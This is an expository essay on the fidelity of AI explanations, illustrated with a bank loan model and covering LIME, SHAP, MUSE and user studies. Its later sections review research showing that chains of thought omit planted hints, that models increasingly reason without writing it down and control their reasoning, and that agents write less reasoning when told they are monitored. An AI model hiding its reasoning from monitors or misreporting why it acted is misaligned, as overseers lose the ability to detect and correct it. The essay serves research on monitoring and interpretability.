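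Such a promise is useful to her even if it no longer describes the bank's current model. But the bank might then have to lend to someone its newer model rates as unlikely to repay, so it would probably want a short deadline. That would make a promise about credit history much less useful than one about paying off a debt.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Researchers have most often tested usefulness in decision support, where a person makes the final decision after seeing a model's advice. Explanations are supposed to produce appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow the advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

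Bansal and colleagues noticed a flaw in earlier experiments that had found explanations helpful. In those experiments, the AI alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would therefore have looked like an improvement.

They therefore chose tasks on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was correct on about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words that LIME had identified as influential.

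On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time with the AI's answer and confidence. Accuracy was no higher, at 88%, when they also saw LIME's explanation of that answer. Explanations of the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, accuracy also rose when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easy to see.

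Later reviews of many experiments mostly agree that the average benefit of explanations is small. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. According to Guo and colleagues, about half of the 370 results in that analysis involved explanations, and the explanations didn't significantly improve decisions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments from 27 articles. People given an AI's advice with explanations did better than people without help, but only slightly better than people given the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. The type of explanation (feature scores, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant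 difference.

These averages may underestimate what people could learn to do with explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) re-examined Vaccaro and colleagues' data and found that only 10 of 74 studies told participants during the main task how well they were doing. A loan officer who used a model every day might learn when to doubt it. But Bansal and colleagues' experiment was one of the ten, and its participants saw after each answer whether it was right, so feedback within a single session isn't always enough.

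Some individual experiments do find benefits. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, laypeople's majority judgements about radiology reports were more likely to match an expert's when an explanation accompanied the AI's advice. Others find that a more convincing explanation can do harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction made more accurate decisions than the AI. The share was similar among people given neutral explanations and lower among those given explanations that a language model had written to be persuasive.

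### Fidelity and task performance

Few experiments vary fidelity and measure how well people then perform a task. Lai and Tan did both in an experiment where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. In a reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, highlighting the words that LIME identified as influential raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (uncertainty range 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 (range 3 to 10). The ranges overlap, so the extra benefit of the more faithful highlights may be small or absent.

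Random words contain no information about the model's reasoning, so highlighting them probably helped by making people follow the AI more often. In this task, people alone were right about 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. If highlights make people follow the AI 10 percentage points more often, whether or not it is right, they gain 8.7 points of accuracy where it is right and lose 1.3 where it is wrong. This is a net gain of 7.4 points, without people getting any better at recognising the AI's mistakes. In the tweet experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, faithful highlights made people adopt a classifier's mistakes more often than random highlights did.

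Bansal and colleagues tested two sets of highlighted phrases. LIME's highlights approximated the model's reasoning, while the person who picked phrases by hand chose the most convincing ones without regard to how the model worked. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two. No explanation helped much in this experiment, and Guo and colleagues suggest this is because people could already judge most of the reviews themselves and the explanations told them little they hadn't noticed. They recommend first testing people without explanations to find out what information they lack. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of experiments with saliency maps, likewise found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the characteristics of the explanations had surprisingly little effect.

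There is no good evidence that explanations with higher fidelity scores lead to better decisions. This is not very surprising, because a loan officer's decision to lend is right if the borrower repays, while a faithful explanation describes the model. The explanation improves her decision only if she knows enough about lending to recognise when the model's reasons are bad.

In some tasks, such as auditing, contesting or changing a decision, the correct answers are facts about the model. If an explanation is wrong about whether the model uses race, or whether paying off a debt would lead to approval, a person who relies on it will reach the wrong answer. The explanation must therefore be faithful on those facts, unless the person has another way to learn them. A high overall fidelity score doesn't guarantee this.

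There is less experimental evidence on these tasks. Guo and colleagues simulated an audit in which the auditor had to decide whether someone had trained a text classifier on toxic comments. The explanations listed the classifier's one to five most important internal features. One or two features didn't improve the auditor's accuracy, three raised it by 2 percentage points, and five raised it by 4. This suggests that more complete explanations help auditors. However, the study varied only the explanations' completeness, not their correctness, and used a language model in place of a human auditor.

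## Adaptability as a reason to accept an approximation

The bank has to explain one model to applicants, loan officers and a regulator, and it will probably replace the model every few years. Writing an exact explanation for each reader and each version takes a lot of work, so developers value three kinds of adaptability, each of which can reduce fidelity. First, the bank can fit an explanation to its reader by changing the detail and vocabulary and by answering follow-up questions. Second, developers can apply one method to many kinds of model. Third, people can keep using a familiar form of explanation after the model changes.

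### One method for every kind of model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue for methods that explain a model only by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. Such a method works on a neural network as well as on a random forest, so developers can use whichever model predicts best. They can also fit the form and length of the explanation to each reader. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050. The explanation can also use terms that the model doesn't. For example, it can refer to words even if the model works on long lists of numbers that stand for them.

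The drawback is that the method has no information about how the model works inside. It can't distinguish a loan model that adds up points from one that applies the written rule, because both give the same decisions. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) notes that these methods can also suffer from sampling variability, so a second run on the same decision may give a different explanation.

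Using one format for every model has a drawback too. Ribeiro and colleagues used a bar chart of word weights to explain how two classifiers classified the sentence "This is not bad". One classifier gives each word its own weight, so the chart suits it. The other is a neural network that responded to "not" and "bad" together. Its chart shows a positive weight for both words, because a sum of separate weights can't show an effect that depends on the two appearing together. A reader could conclude from the chart that the network treats "bad" as praise.

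Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that local explanations may be inconsistent with one another, because a flexible model can use the same feature in different ways. They also accept that some domains may require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, which may rule out a black box, and that a readable model can be preferable when it is equally accurate. Their case is therefore strongest for text and images, and weaker for a loan model with a few meaningful inputs, where Rudin's evidence suggests that a readable model may do as well.

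### Keeping the format when the model changes

A company that replaces one readable model with another may have to teach its staff to read a new kind of explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a model-agnostic method lets the company switch models and keep the same format. The company still has to refit the explanations to the new model, though, and the old format may suit that model less well.

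Suppose the bank always publishes the best rule that uses a single fact. It then adopts a model that approves anyone with at least two of three advantages: a job, no debt and a long credit history. The new model changes the decision for only one of the eight kinds of applicant, approving people with no job, no debt and a long history. The job rule's fidelity falls from 87.5% to 75%, which ties it for best with "approve if no debt" and "approve if long history", so the bank can now publish any of the three. Customers would still see a one-line rule, with no sign that it had become less accurate.

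The bank would have to measure fidelity again after every change and be willing to give up the one-line format. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME lets a developer include as many words as an explanation needs to stay faithful, or show an explanation only when it is accurate enough.

### Choosing how much to tell

Adapting an explanation to its reader usually means shortening it, which a developer can do by leaving things out or by replacing the true account with a simpler one. In an early experiment, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, 2013) tested the two separately by varying explanations' completeness and soundness (how true their statements are).

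The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to songs that a program had recommended and said why they thought it had chosen each one. The program selected songs by a vote of 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations described those trees, less sound ones described a single tree fitted to imitate them, and the least sound gave a rule with only one feature, such as loudness. The researchers varied completeness by changing how many kinds of information participants received and how many they saw of the 15 similar listeners used to make the recommendations.

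| Soundness | Completeness | Understanding of the program | Benefit compared with effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | three of the four best scores | fairly high |
| Medium | Medium | mostly among the lowest scores | low |
| High | Low | among the lowest scores | low |
| Low | High | second-highest average | highest |

The fullest explanations worked best in the study by Kulesza and colleagues, who had expected the medium version to do best and the fullest one to overload people. This is evidence against the assumption that ordinary readers need an approximation. But sessions lasted up to two hours, and few loan applicants would spend that long.

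The last row gives some support to approximation. If users think a full explanation isn't worth their attention, Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to reduce soundness and preserve completeness. The evidence is weak because each group had only four or five people. The same group also gave the three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations, and one member complained that the program kept citing loudness. The one-feature sheets listed the other features as "not used for this prediction", although the real program combined trees that used several features. The experiment therefore can't show how people would react to a simplification that was labelled as one.

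### Letting the reader choose the features

*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents MUSE, a method that lets the reader choose what an explanation focuses on. MUSE produces rules at two levels. The outer rules divide cases into groups, and the inner rules describe what the model does within each group. A doctor interested in exercise and smoking can ask for groups based on those two factors. MUSE then searches for rules that score well on a weighted sum of fidelity, simplicity and lack of ambiguity, with limits on the number of rules and groups.

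The loan model shows that this kind of adaptation need not reduce fidelity, since each explanation below matches the model for all eight kinds of applicant.

| The reader asks about | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Debt | Without debt, you need a job. With debt, you need a job and a long history. |
| Credit history | With a long history, you need a job. With a short one, you need a job and no debt. |
| Employment | Without a job, we refuse you. With a job, we approve you unless you have both debt and a short history. |

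For a larger model, limits on the explanation's length cause some loss of fidelity. On a neural network that diagnosed depression, MUSE's uncustomised explanations reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of ten conditions per rule, while rival methods needed at least twenty. Restricting the groups to features that a reader has chosen can't improve the best achievable score and may lower it, but Lakkaraju and colleagues don't report by how much. They compared customised explanations only with those of rival methods at the same fidelity, and found that MUSE needed 22% to 38% fewer rules.

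A user study also tested whether people could use MUSE explanations. Participants with a standard explanation answered 94.5% of questions about the depression model correctly and took 160 seconds per question. A separate group of 11 people, who saw explanations customised to each question, answered 98.3% correctly and took 78 seconds per question. Customising therefore made the explanations much easier to use. But the researchers marked an answer as correct if it agreed with the explanation, whether or not it was true of the model, so the study doesn't show whether people learned more about the model.

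### Explanations that language models rewrite

Schmid and Wrede (2022) argue in *What is Missing in XAI So Far?* that adjusting an explanation once to a reader's background isn't enough, because her understanding keeps changing. The explainer has to keep checking what she has understood, as people do in conversation. Language models have since made it easy to do something like this for every reader.

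*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports an experiment that added text written by a language model to seven types of chart used to explain AI systems. With the text, participants rated their understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale and their trust 0.26 points higher, and the gains were larger for those who had seen fewer such charts before. These ratings don't show whether what participants thought they understood was true.

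People's behaviour gives more reason for concern. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) compared a chat interface with a dashboard of explanations. People who used the chat understood the AI system better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much, and a chat agent powered by a language model made this worse. He and Aishwarya suspect that both interfaces gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning they thought they understood the system better than they did.

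A language model can also introduce errors of its own. *PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns a reader's preferences from feedback, rewrites the output of an explanation method to suit them, and checks that the text gives the right numbers and leaves out nothing required. Checks like these can catch text that misreports its source. But if the source is a LIME explanation that misdescribes the model being explained, the text can pass every check and still be wrong.

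### The line between omission and misrepresentation

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for "Explanatory AI", their term for systems whose main purpose is to help people make sense of a recommendation. They interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. The nurses wanted explanations linked to their patients and never asked how an algorithm worked. One expert said the danger keeps rising as explanations move further from the model's raw numbers.

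Meske and colleagues take an explanation's fidelity to mean its correspondence to the model that made the decision. Leaving out detail makes an explanation less complete but not less faithful, as long as what remains is true of the model. A coarser restatement is acceptable if it preserves the structure relevant to the decision and is presented as an approximation. Giving a reason the model doesn't support is misrepresentation and is never acceptable. Higher stakes call for fewer omissions and stricter checks, and by default the system should withhold anything it can't verify.

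By this standard, the bank may tell the applicant with a job, debt and a short credit history that it would have approved her without the debt. This is true, although it leaves out her credit history. A leaflet could say "We usually approve people with a job, but there are exceptions", since the bank approves three of the four kinds of applicant with a job and the statement includes the caveat about exceptions. The same statement would not be an acceptable answer to her, because it omits everything that decided her case. Stating the job rule without qualification would be a misrepresentation to any reader.

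This conflicts with the advice of Kulesza and colleagues, who would give up soundness before completeness. In their music experiment, people given true but incomplete explanations understood the program poorly. Meske and colleagues didn't test their designs on users, so they have no experimental evidence against this. Still, false statements about why the bank refused someone can do more harm than ones about why a program picked a song, and the music experiment is too small to justify that risk.

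Meske and colleagues recognise that a true but simplified explanation can mislead. Simplifying for a beginner may remove an important qualification, and beginners are the least likely to notice. The rule also requires someone to decide which facts an explanation must always include. Meske and colleagues assign this decision to experts in the field and the organisation that uses the system, in this case the bank.

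### Picking a convenient story

The main objection to adaptability is that anyone who can adapt an explanation can also choose the version that suits them. For example, a method that lets a doctor ask about smoking can also let a developer leave out race. Lakkaraju and Bastani built their misleading explanations of a bail model by adding constraints to MUSE that required the rules to include some features and leave out others.

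A developer can find a convenient version without any such engineering, because standard methods often give conflicting explanations of the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often encountered such conflicts. It also compares six methods on models trained on four datasets. One measure is the share of the k most important features that two explanations have in common, and a stricter one counts only those with the same rank in both. For a classifier of news articles, with k set to 11 words, the stricter measure was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

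Disagreement varied widely. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked image regions in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Two other methods, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the general merits of a method, such as its theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausibility over fidelity. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, only two proposed using a measure such as fidelity to resolve them. If practitioners with no stake in the answer choose explanations this way, a bank that wants to avoid complaints could easily choose an unfaithful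 one.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that developers can control how much explanation methods disagree about it. This could leave a developer fewer differing explanations to choose from, but methods can agree and still be wrong.

### One detailed account behind every version

A defender of adaptability can reply that explanations may differ as long as they are all consistent with one more detailed account. The loan model shows that this is sometimes right. For the refused applicant with a job, debt and a short history, a method that changes one fact at a time finds that her job made no difference, because the bank would have refused her without it too. SHAP divides the gap between the average approval rate of 3/8 and her refusal among her three facts, giving +5/24 to her job and −7/24 each to her debt and short history. The results for her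 job differ, but both follow from the same table of eight applicants. The two methods answer different questions, and the bank could honestly give either result if it stated the question.

This defence doesn't work for some other disagreements. Krishna and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who had seen one explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted towards granting it. If both methods were answering the same question, no single account could include both answers. Nobody has a readable account of a large network that is detailed enough to settle such a disagreement, but an analyst can test many such claims by changing an input and running the network again.

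The detailed account also has to be faithful. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) fits one surrogate tree near a decision and derives several kinds of explanation from it, including counterfactuals, so that a reader's follow-up questions get consistent answers. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues) builds a tree of explanations at several levels, including groups of cases. Both designs prevent explanations from contradicting one another, but they are only as accurate as the explanations they start from. If the bank derived every answer from the job rule, it would consistently tell the refused applicant that paying off her debt made no difference, which is false. *LIMEtree* also offers guarantees of local fidelity, which matter more to her than consistency.

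Even when a bank's explanation is perfectly faithful, the bank can choose which true statements to pass on. Letting the reader choose the question, as MUSE does, removes much of that freedom. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's small test, most law students who could ask for explanations organised by race or gender rejected the bail model. But those students knew what to ask about, whereas a loan applicant who doesn't know that the bank considers her credit history won't ask about it. The bank would therefore also have to tell her which facts the model uses. That takes one sentence for the loan model, but for a model with thousands of inputs someone still has to choose which ones to mention.

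## Language models: written reasoning and simplified copies of the network

Anyone can check an explanation of the bank's loan model against all eight kinds of applicant, but a large language model has billions of adjustable numbers and accepts any text as input, so nobody can check an explanation of it as completely. One way to explain these models is to read the reasoning that many of them write before answering. Another is to study a simplified copy of part of the network. Developers defend both approximations for the same reasons as before. Written reasoning is easy to trust, helps people catch misbehaviour, and suits any question a user asks. Simplified copies are mainly for researchers, who value them for what they help to find.

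### Why written reasoning can differ from the computation

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through its layers once, which is called a forward pass, and then adds the new token to the text. If a calculation is too long for one pass, the model has to write out intermediate steps and use them in later passes. This written reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT), therefore helps models with hard problems.

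But a model can compute a lot within each pass that it never writes down. Its answer may be fixed before the written reasoning starts, or may not depend on that reasoning at all. Training typically rewards correct final answers, whether or not the written reasoning describes how the model reached them.

Suppose the bank uses a language model to decide loans, and one applicant's file contains a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model writes sensible paragraphs about her debt and short credit history, then refuses her. If it would have approved her without the note, those paragraphs leave out what decided her case, and she can't tell from reading them.

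Researchers often treat such text as an explanation anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

### Planting a hint

Researchers test the fidelity of written reasoning by planting something like the manager's note and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes an early test of this kind by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who compared similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention it.

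Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later gave models multiple-choice questions along with a clue to the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. In its tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 often used a clue without acknowledging it. METR, which evaluates AI models, repeated and extended the test in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). The paper argues that a chain of thought is better understood as a scratchpad than as a report, and should be most informative when the model can't do the task without it.

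METR replaced the multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess, with mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which could be decoded only by doing arithmetic or solving a brainteaser. For each clue, it estimated the probability that the model would assign to the right answer without writing anything down. Anthropic's original clues were so simple that every model tested could use them in a single pass, so there was little reason for them to appear in the written reasoning.

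The results depend on what counts as faithful. A strict definition requires the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, and models often failed to do so even when the clue was complex. METR's relaxed definition only requires the reasoning to show every major step from the clue to the answer. Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three that plausibly failed to meet the relaxed definition.

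The relaxed definition allows some odd explanations. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This explanation meets the definition because it includes all the arithmetic, although it gives a false account of where the arithmetic came from. A researcher looking for suspicious reasoning would notice this at once, but a similar explanation would misinform a loan applicant about why the bank refused her.

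In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) raise a different objection, that the strict test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text can't include everything that happened in a large network, so it will omit some influences. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed on other measures of fidelity. The incompleteness defence works for minor influences, but it doesn't help much when the omitted hint changed the answer.

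METR also tested whether a second model could detect the use of a clue it hadn't been shown. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. It caught about 99% even when the clue was simple enough to use without written reasoning. So a chain of thought can fail as an explanation and still be very useful to someone monitoring the model.

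These figures probably overstate how well the detector would do in practice. The models usually ignored the clues, so METR used an unnatural prompt to counter this, and the prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often. Even with these error rates, a detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case if only one run in a thousand involved the behaviour of interest.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that a monitor may not understand a model's reasoning even when the model needs to write it down. The paper distinguishes why a model gave an answer from what steps it took. The dream example shows only the steps.

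### Models that need less written reasoning

METR's most reassuring result concerns tasks that are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. The range of such tasks has since shrunk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

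凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best among the tested models was problems that would take such a student about six minutes. A model that can do this could also do a fair amount of other reasoning that never appears in its text.

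Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) found that all the leading models it tested had little of this ability. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models leave content out without being asked.

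According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. This complicates the argument from adaptability, because a model that can tailor its own reasoning can also leave out the part its overseers most need.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) links unwritten reasoning to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. Models that predict better can do more without a chain of thought, and some changes to the network's design also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to become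 harder as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence for the link with pretraining and asks all leading developers to publish their figures.

The outlook had been better a year earlier. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading the reasoning was much more effective than looking only at actions and final outputs, and that models which reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. It also found a way to improve fidelity by using more computing power to produce the answer. A smaller model that reasons at length can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor.

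Developers may also be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for reasoning that reduces a reader's uncertainty about the model's output. The reward improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less informative, for instance because earlier training had compressed it. But the reward measures how well the text predicts the output, so it has the same weakness as scoring a surrogate on agreement. The text could score well without showing how the model reached its output, just as the job rule predicts most of the bank's decisions without showing how the bank made them.

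AISI still considers monitoring the chain of thought worthwhile, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. For that purpose, an incomplete chain of thought is much better than none. But it is a poor basis for telling an applicant why she was refused, and recent evidence has weakened it further.

### Sparse autoencoders

The alternative is to look inside the network. Its basic units are neurons, which each produce a number at every token. Early researchers hoped to explain a network by identifying what each neuron responds to, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores concepts in overlapping groups of neurons.

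A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these concepts. It takes the list of numbers x that the original network has produced at some point, converts it into a much longer list f, and rebuilds x from that:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU changes negative numbers to zero, and training sets the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. Each entry in f is called a feature. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, so one might stand for legal language and another for the city of Paris. In a standard version, training makes this sum as small as possible over many texts:

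|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

As in LIME's formula, the first term is infidelity (here the squared difference between the original and rebuilt numbers) and the second is a penalty for complexity, weighted by λ. The penalty makes most features zero, so a person has only a few to read for each token.

Suppose x combines four concepts with strengths 4, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.3, and the autoencoder has learned a separate, non-overlapping feature of standard size for each. The penalty then lowers every strength by λ/2 and removes any concept weaker than λ/2.

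| λ | Strengths in the copy | Active features | Squared error, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 1.5, 0.8, 0.3 | 4 | 0% |
| 1 | 3.5, 1, 0.3, 0 | 3 | 4% |
| 2 | 3, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 37% |

The copy loses the weakest concepts first and understates the strength of those it keeps. Some newer designs fix the number of active features instead of penalising their strengths. Here, keeping only the strongest concept at its full strength would give an error of 16%, compared with 37% in the last row. Either way, a weak concept disappears, even if it determines the model's answer.

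Squared error is therefore a limited guide, so researchers also put the rebuilt numbers back into the original network and measure how much worse its predictions become. This shows whether the lost information mattered to the network on average, but not whether the features are the concepts the network uses. Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that the usual overall scores often can't show whether an autoencoder has captured anything the network learned.

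### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the network's state at one point, but not the calculation that produced it. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a copy of the calculation itself. They tested the method on simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model.

Each layer of a transformer language model has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons and processes the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which uses sparse features to predict the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

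To explain the answer to a particular prompt, a researcher builds a local replacement model:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and record what happens at every layer.
2. Put the transcoder's features in place of the MLPs, and keep the recorded attention patterns and scaling factors fixed.
3. At each token and layer, subtract the transcoder's output from the MLP's real output. Add the difference back as an "error node".
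4. Calculate how much each feature, error node and input token contributes to later features and to the answer.

With everything else fixed, these contributions simply add up, so the researcher can draw them as a network of arrows called an attribution graph.

The error nodes make the local copy match the original exactly on that prompt. Suppose the real MLPs add 5 units of support for the answer "Austin" and the transcoder accounts for 3.5. The error nodes supply the other 1.5, so the copy gives the right total, but 30% of it has no explanation. A perfect match is therefore not evidence that the graph is a good explanation. A better measure is how much of the answer comes through features people can interpret. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the network moved information from one word to another.

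Without error nodes or recorded values, the copy does much worse. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, reports that the copy built with the largest transcoder chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. This is far better than chance, since the model has thousands of tokens to choose from. But on the other half of prompts, someone who relied on the copy alone would be studying a network that gives a different answer.

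The error nodes are the most defensible part of the design because they show readers of the graph where the explanation stops, which a LIME chart usually doesn't do. The bank would be doing the same if it published a rule that covered six kinds of applicant and asked the other two to enquire.

An error is harder to notice when it changes the steps but not the answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how this can happen in a small logical model whose workings are known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same results. Suppose a language model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it first identifies the state as Texas, then the capital as Austin. A cross-layer feature could respond to the question and write "Austin" directly into the later layer. This lowers the sparsity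 penalty because it uses one feature instead of two, but the graph then omits the Texas step.

The evidence for such shortcuts in real language models is preliminary. Cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes produced sharply different explanations of the same behaviour, so at least one explanation was wrong or seriously incomplete. As with the loan model's points scheme and written rule, different methods led to the same outputs. A researcher can test an explanation by changing the supposed intermediate step in the original network and seeing whether the answer changes. Attribution graphs are a reasonable source of ideas for such experiments but a weak substitute for them.

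### Reading the neurons themselves

Researchers built these copies because they thought individual neurons were unreadable. Several recent studies suggest that they gave up on neurons too soon. If so, some of the approximation may be unnecessary.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that superposition was mostly a misreading of early evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find one of the examples that had persuaded researchers of superposition. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately, and that about another 7% have two related functions. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on what counts as one function and on how many weak responses the analyst includes.

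*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron fired on texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron made the model more likely to write "John". In the samples studied, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

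MLP neurons also seem to be as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they traced circuits through the neurons directly. Using neurons removes one important source of infidelity, because a neuron is part of the network being explained and can't be an artifact of a second network.

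The analyst also has to approximate when choosing which neurons to ignore and when describing the rest in words. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, did both for a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. Their written descriptions could be used to distinguish random text from passages that made a neuron fire, with 95% accuracy. Simulating strong activations from the descriptions reversed 73% of the reversible damage from switching the neuron off, so the descriptions were useful but missed about a quarter of that effect.

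The number of neurons is a bigger obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but many more of them in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token, and the largest about 286,000. For the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the share they kept rises from about 8% to 18% when a part of the network they had left untouched is included.

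Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one word, so someone, or more likely another AI system, has to group and summarise them. The summary may leave out what matters. Readable neurons reduce the need for learned copies, but they do not make a short, exact explanation possible. They still give researchers a better starting point, because a summary can be checked against parts that exist in the network.

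### Usefulness as the standard

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that researchers should judge such methods more by how well they work on concrete tasks and less by how completely they reverse-engineer a network. Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders prompted this view. When the team tried using them to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, a linear probe did better, especially on requests unlike those in its training data. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained directly on the network's internal numbers, so it can use information that a sparse autoencoder's copy loses.

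This is the argument from usefulness with researchers as the users, and it is persuasive for detection. Someone who only wants to block harmful requests benefits from a faithful account of how the network represents those requests only if it improves the detector.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) held neurons to the same standard and got similar results. Neurons chosen for their apparent meaning generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

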